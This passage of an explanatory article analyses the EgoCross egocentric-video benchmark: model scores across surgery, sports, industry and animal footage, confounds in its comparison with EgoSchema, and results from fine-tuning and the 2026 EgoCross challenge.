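Locating can mean finding where a tool is in the picture or when an event happens. Some of the footage is first-person video only in a loose sense. For 183 of the surgery questions, the camera is inside the patient's abdomen and shows the instruments from close up.

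GPT-4.1 scored 52.6% overall on the multiple-choice version and Gemini scored 53.0%. When they had to answer in their own words, they scored 26.7% and 34.4%. Despite extra training on first-person video of everyday settings such as kitchens and living rooms, EgoGPT scored only 30.7% on the multiple-choice version, below every general-purpose model.

### Were the questions equally hard?

Li and colleagues compared EgoCross with EgoSchema to measure how much unfamiliar settings lower a model's accuracy. They sorted EgoSchema's public questions by keywords, checked the results by hand and kept five question types that also occur in EgoCross. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.6% on the 193 EgoSchema questions and 43.1% on the 350 from EgoCross. Correcting for the different numbers of answer options widens the gap, to 67% against 24%.

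The team matched questions by type but not by difficulty, and even the types don't match well. Scores drop most on locating actions in time, from 92.3% on EgoSchema to 34.1% on EgoCross. To answer one EgoCross question of this type, a model must identify the second at which a surgeon's assistant first grasps a specimen bag. EgoSchema's rules excluded "When" questions, so those sorted into this type, by keywords such as "before", "during" and "key moments when", are probably about the gist of a stage in the video. Without this type, the scores are 70.7% on EgoSchema and 48.2% on EgoCross, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22. Differences in difficulty may still explain part of the remaining gap, since one frame is often enough to answer an EgoSchema question.

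The EgoCross results also suggest that difficulty depends heavily on the question. Surgery is far from daily life, yet Gemini correctly predicted what would come next 79% of the time. Operations follow standard phases, which a model can learn from text. In extreme sports, where a typical question is whether the athlete will turn left or right, Gemini's prediction accuracy was close to chance. One question about circuit-board repair is how many types of object are visible in ten seconds, with 10, 11, 12 and 13 as options. The answer depends on what the annotators counted as a type, so an experienced technician might get it wrong too.

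The models also mostly received only one frame every two seconds, or about seven for an average sports clip, which is very few for following a jump or a spin. The drop in scores from EgoSchema to EgoCross is real, but it combines the effects of unfamiliar content, finer questions and sparse frames. A fairer test would ask questions from the same templates about everyday and specialist footage, and include human scores for both.

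### What training and better instructions recovered

Li and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 70% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. The score rose from 37.8% to 43.8% when the prompt described the domain, and to 43.5% with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and a reward favors the good ones, raised it to 60.1%. However, the starting score was lower because the team used faster software. With the normal software, the untrained model scored 44.8% on the full set, so the true gain may be closer to 15 points than 22. The team also split the questions at random, so the model trained on the same domains and question templates that it was tested on. The result shows that the model could adapt to these four domains, but not that it would do better in a new one.

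The 2026 EgoCross challenge allowed much less training data. In one of its two tracks, teams had to use the small model Qwen3-VL-4B and received 80 example questions. *The First EgoCross Challenge at EgoVis 2026* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on these examples raised the model's score only from 45.1% to 46.1%. The winning team reached 67.0%, mainly by changing the instructions and the presentation of frames to suit each domain and question type. It used the original model for surgery and animals, and the fine-tuned one for industry and sports.

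An improvement this large without much new training suggests that the model already recognized much of what the clips showed, and that the original way of asking did not bring it out. But teams made more than 1,500 submissions, all scored on the same 957 questions. They could have kept whatever happened to work on those questions, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

No approach was best in every setting. In the track that allowed other models, a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came third with 65.9%. It scored 74.9% on surgery, ahead of the other two teams in the top three, which used Qwen3-VL-4B and scored 65.7% and 58.7%. On circuit-board repair, the Gemini system scored 59.2% and the runner-up's small model scored 82.9%. The larger model's medical knowledge probably helped with surgery, while familiarity with the benchmark's naming and counting conventions seems to help with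 the repair questions.
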